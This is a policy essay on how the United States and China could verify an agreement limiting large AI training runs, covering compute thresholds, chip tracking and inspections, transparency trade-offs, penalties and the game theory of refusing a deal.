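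If the two countries set the threshold at 10²⁶, a government that wanted to hide a run of that size would have to buy a billion dollars' worth of chips and find as much electricity as about 37,000 American homes use. A run of 10²⁴ needs only about 40 servers, which fit in one room, and many companies and universities have such rooms for legitimate reasons. Spreading the larger run over a year would help a cheating government only a little, because it would still need 8,000 chips and others would have longer to notice.

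### Counting chips and checking their work

Two technical studies describe how monitors could check an agreement to limit AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would start by locating AI chips. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because a country could spread a training run over several sites, whereas very few factories make the chips. Inspectors could visit known data centres, count the chips and install cameras straight away.

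Later, chips might report their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. This works only if nobody has tampered with the chip, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better security first.

An inventory of chips shows only how much computing a country could do. To check what it did, monitors could use "compute accounting", which resembles the way IAEA inspectors account for plutonium. For example, a data centre with 40,000 H100s provides 3.6 million chip-days in 90 days, and a forbidden training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 2.9 million. If monitors can confirm how 80 percent of those chip-days were used, the remaining 720,000 are only about a quarter of what the forbidden run needs.

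A forbidden run is harder to detect across a whole country. If a country has two million such chips, the run would use only 1.6 percent of their computing time over 90 days. Monitors would have to account for more than 98 percent of all use to rule out such a run. Inspectors face the same difficulty at large plutonium plants.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six "layers" of verification, three that use equipment and three that rely on people. The table also includes the inspections that Scher and Thiergart propose.

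| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' counts and cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they should | Usable now |
| Security features built into chips | What each chip computed | Unsolved problems; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Largely untested; engineers could add some versions to existing chips |
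| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved problems; needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | False declarations and hidden sites | Nearly ready, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of what a site did | Simple, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Agencies can do it alone, but others can't easily check their claims |

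Replacing chips could be expensive. At the H100 prices above, two million of them would cost about $60 billion.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers would need less than two years to design and test one kind of secure processor, which sits beside an AI chip and checks its work. They expected most other methods to need years of research. They also liked the simpler idea of restricting the flow of data in and out of small groups of chips. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

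Two years later, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), still describes the available verification mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more tests.

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance alone, and that using them together would guard against the failure of any one. But they say a determined state could probably get around the equipment until researchers make substantial progress. For now, an agreement would therefore depend mostly on inspectors, informers and spies.

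A secret is more likely to be reported when many people know it. If each person who knows about a hidden training run has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent with 200 people and 18 percent with 20. But a government can frighten all its staff into silence, so their chances aren't independent. The Soviet germ weapons programme stayed secret for years despite its huge staff.

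Some writers think the simple methods are good enough. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside staff would make an unapproved run about as hard to hide as a plane leaving a runway in view of air-traffic control. That is plausible for data centres the inspectors know about, but they would also have to find any that had been kept secret.

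NIPP (2026), the think tank where Trachtenberg works, calls the whole approach a category error. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, and that the real competition is over chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a good argument against counting AI systems, but a weaker one against Daley's agreement, which counts chips.

### Better monitoring, more secrets

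To check a training run, monitors may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how hard they are working. The same facts reveal how quickly a country could mobilise computing in a crisis, and how a company organises its most valuable work. Daley argues that the transparency–security trade-off could get worse by itself in AI, through a cycle:

1. A country that fears spying restricts what monitors can see.
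2. With less to go on, monitors are less sure that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country point to the doubt and demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first country more afraid of spying.

Better technology may not break the cycle, because software that can detect a forbidden run in a site's records could also reveal when a laboratory carries out its experiments. A country that hands over records today must also consider what better software will find in them in ten years.

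For the third step, Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Opponents of a complete test ban correctly pointed out that a bomb in a large underground cavity would shake the ground less. But nobody knew how practical it would be to dig such a cavity in secret, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. Seismology could not settle how much doubt the governments should accept, or whether to hold three inspections a year or seven. An AI agreement would raise similar questions, such as how large an undeclared run monitors must be able to catch, and how soon.

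Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing monitoring to show whether a country is complying while revealing as little else as possible. The inspected country should also be able to check what the monitors kept. The scanner at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk did something similar for the INF Treaty, but inspectors used it to check one question about one canister at a time, while AI monitors would collect records for years. Daley accepts that nobody has shown filterability can work against a determined state.

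He also wants the two countries to test monitoring methods together before they start bargaining. Scientists preparing for the 1996 test-ban treaty spent two decades on this work, which would be far too long for AI.

Daley predicts this cycle, but governments have sometimes stopped a similar one. In the INF talks, the United States dropped its own demand to inspect any site. It could do so safely because a few hidden missiles would hardly matter, but a single hidden AI training run might matter much more.

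### A threshold that goes out of date

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will need much less later:

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100 chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 400 |
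| 6 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 44 |

After two years, a company could stay just under a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations and still train a model that would take nearly 9 × 10²⁶ today. The company would break no rule, and the other country would get no warning.

Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut computing needs by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress. Developers can now also improve a model's results by letting it reason for longer when it answers, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

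An agreement therefore needs a way to change its threshold. The naval treaty of 1922 fixed its numbers for years, while the ozone treaty's members can tighten their schedule by a two-thirds vote. In an agreement between two countries, a two-thirds vote would need both of them, so either could block a change. A formula that adjusts the threshold automatically, like the one that sets the bluefin tuna quota, may work better. For example, the threshold could fall by two-thirds every year unless both countries agreed to stop it. A country that wanted a looser rule would then have to persuade the other.

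Lowering the threshold keeps up with better training methods only for a while, because by the sixth year monitors would be looking for as few as 44 chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into such methods too, although they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They expect to check compliance mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Deciding which research to forbid would still be hard, since a cheaper way to train a medical model might work just as well for a general one.

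### Responding in time

The United States and the Soviet Union argued about the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years, but a dispute over an AI training run may have to be settled within weeks. If monitors notice an undeclared 90-day run on day 30 and the governments take two months to agree on a response, the model will already be finished and its owner can copy it. Daley therefore wants a rapid procedure for challenges, and penalties that the two countries have agreed in advance. These could range from closer inspection to suspending access to each other's markets. A small penalty for a small breach is also more believable than a threat to end the agreement over a late declaration.

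Chips are the most obvious reward for joining. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), a Korea Times opinion article, puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 and the EU's at about 5. Most other countries have to buy or rent what they need. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested sorting countries into tiers for chip exports and using chips to bargain with states that lean towards neither the United States nor China. The draft by Scher and colleagues would deny chips to countries that stayed out, much as the ozone treaty's members refused to trade in CFCs with outsiders.

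Offering chips in return for limits on AI would work less well on China, which makes chips of its own. The United States has also traded access to its chips for other things. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume selling certain AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December it approved sales of Nvidia's better H200, according to Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*. China has less reason to accept limits in return for chips it can already buy.

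Verification could let the United States offer China better terms. Baker and colleagues point out that if the United States could check how buyers used its chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. China would get better chips, and American companies would get the revenue. Renting out computing time would give the supplier even more control than selling chips, because it can cut off a customer's access but can't take back a chip it has sold.

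*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes a harsher proposal. It argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. Carrying out the threat could be costly. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and it restricted exports of them in 2025 during a trade dispute.

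Shared benefits may matter more than penalties to countries with no prospect of building leading models. As Wasil and colleagues note, the IAEA and the OPCW help their members with peaceful uses of nuclear energy and chemistry, and an AI agreement could share safe applications in the same way. But nuclear assistance sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. Letting countries use a model over the internet without giving them its weights would reduce the risk of similar diversion.

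The agreement would also need rules for leaving. A party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw on three months' notice, which is as long as the training run in the example. A longer period, with monitoring until the last day, would give the other side time to prepare. Japan had to give two years' notice under the Washington naval treaty. But a country that left an AI agreement would keep all its chips, and Scher and colleagues concede that it might then move quickly. They say it could need a decade or more if the parties had first dismantled their chips and chip factories.

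### Three other designs

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their draft treaty is far stricter than Daley's agreement. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. At the speeds above, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

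The ban would last until researchers could make such AI safe, which could take decades. It would rule out new training runs as large as the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models. MIRI's team acknowledges that neither government is worried enough to sign, and suggests starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

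The lower threshold makes the treaty much harder to verify. Baker and colleagues considered training runs that use thousands of chips for several months, so their findings don't show that monitors could detect a run that uses 320. MIRI's draft therefore depends on finding nearly all the chips in the world, including those that companies have already bought.

An agency like the IAEA, which 22 political leaders asked the UN to consider in September, would spread inspection work among many countries. Its staff might seem more neutral than American or Chinese inspectors. But if it could only report breaches to the Security Council, as the IAEA does, the United States and China could each veto any punishment. MIRI's draft instead puts those two countries in charge from the start, through a council that others could join later.

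Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They expect that if a state sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance, it will sabotage the project, first by hacking and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. States that expect this response should be deterred from making such a bid.

| | Daley's agreement | MIRI's draft | IAEA-like agency | Deterrence |
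|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What states may not do** | Train large models in secret | Train large models, or do research towards superintelligence | Whatever its members agree to ban | Make a bid for dominance |
| **Who checks** | A joint technical body | Inspectors and national intelligence | International staff | Each state's intelligence |
| **Response to a breach** | Penalties agreed in advance | Sanctions, then disruption | A report to governments | Sabotage or attack |

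Governments can use threats to deter rivals without a treaty, but they still have reason to want inspectors, because deterrence depends on good information. Suppose a rival runs a forbidden project in 2 years out of 100. Intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 80 percent of those years, and also in 5 percent of the other years. Only about one alarm in four would be correct, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack an innocent rival. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 0.5 percent, about three in four alarms would be correct.

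MIRI's draft would also ultimately let its members go beyond sanctions and use force to disrupt a dangerous project. The nuclear record is discouraging, since Israel's attack on Iraq's reactor only led Iraq to put more effort into its secret programme.

### Why a confident leader would refuse

Daley says his agreement would appeal only to countries that don't expect a small lead to become a lasting one. If a lead could last, warning would help the country that is behind and hurt the one in front.

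Even with perfect verification, rivals can fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win. Suppose a lasting lead is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and each side loses 10 by racing, whoever wins. A leader that puts its chance of winning at 80 percent expects a net 70 from racing, so it will refuse an equal split worth 50. If its rival agrees about the odds, the rival expects only 10, and both would accept a deal that gave the leader between 70 and 90. But if the rival thinks its own chances are even, it expects 40. The two then want at least 110 between them and have only 100 to share, so they cannot agree even though neither is worried about cheating.

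President Trump's view is close to the leader's in this example. He opposes slowing down and says that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026), *AI slow down*. Good monitoring wouldn't address his objection, but it would address the concern of his vice-president, JD Vance. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that when Vance was asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

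A shared danger could change the calculation. If the race also carries a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which each side would lose 500, the expected value of racing falls by 50 for each, to 20 for the leader and −10 for the rival. Both would then prefer an equal split. MIRI's case for its treaty depends on governments coming to believe something like this.

Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese officials and companies think AI that rapidly improves itself is still far away, partly because China is short of computing power. They worry more about political and social risks, and the companies want to move faster to catch up. The country that is behind may therefore refuse a limit as well.

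ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down without any agreement. It estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the gap might not shrink much. The United States would then lose less by slowing down, though it would also have less reason to sign an agreement. But a lead of six or seven months is only about as long as two consecutive 90-day runs in the example, which gives little reason to be confident that it will last.
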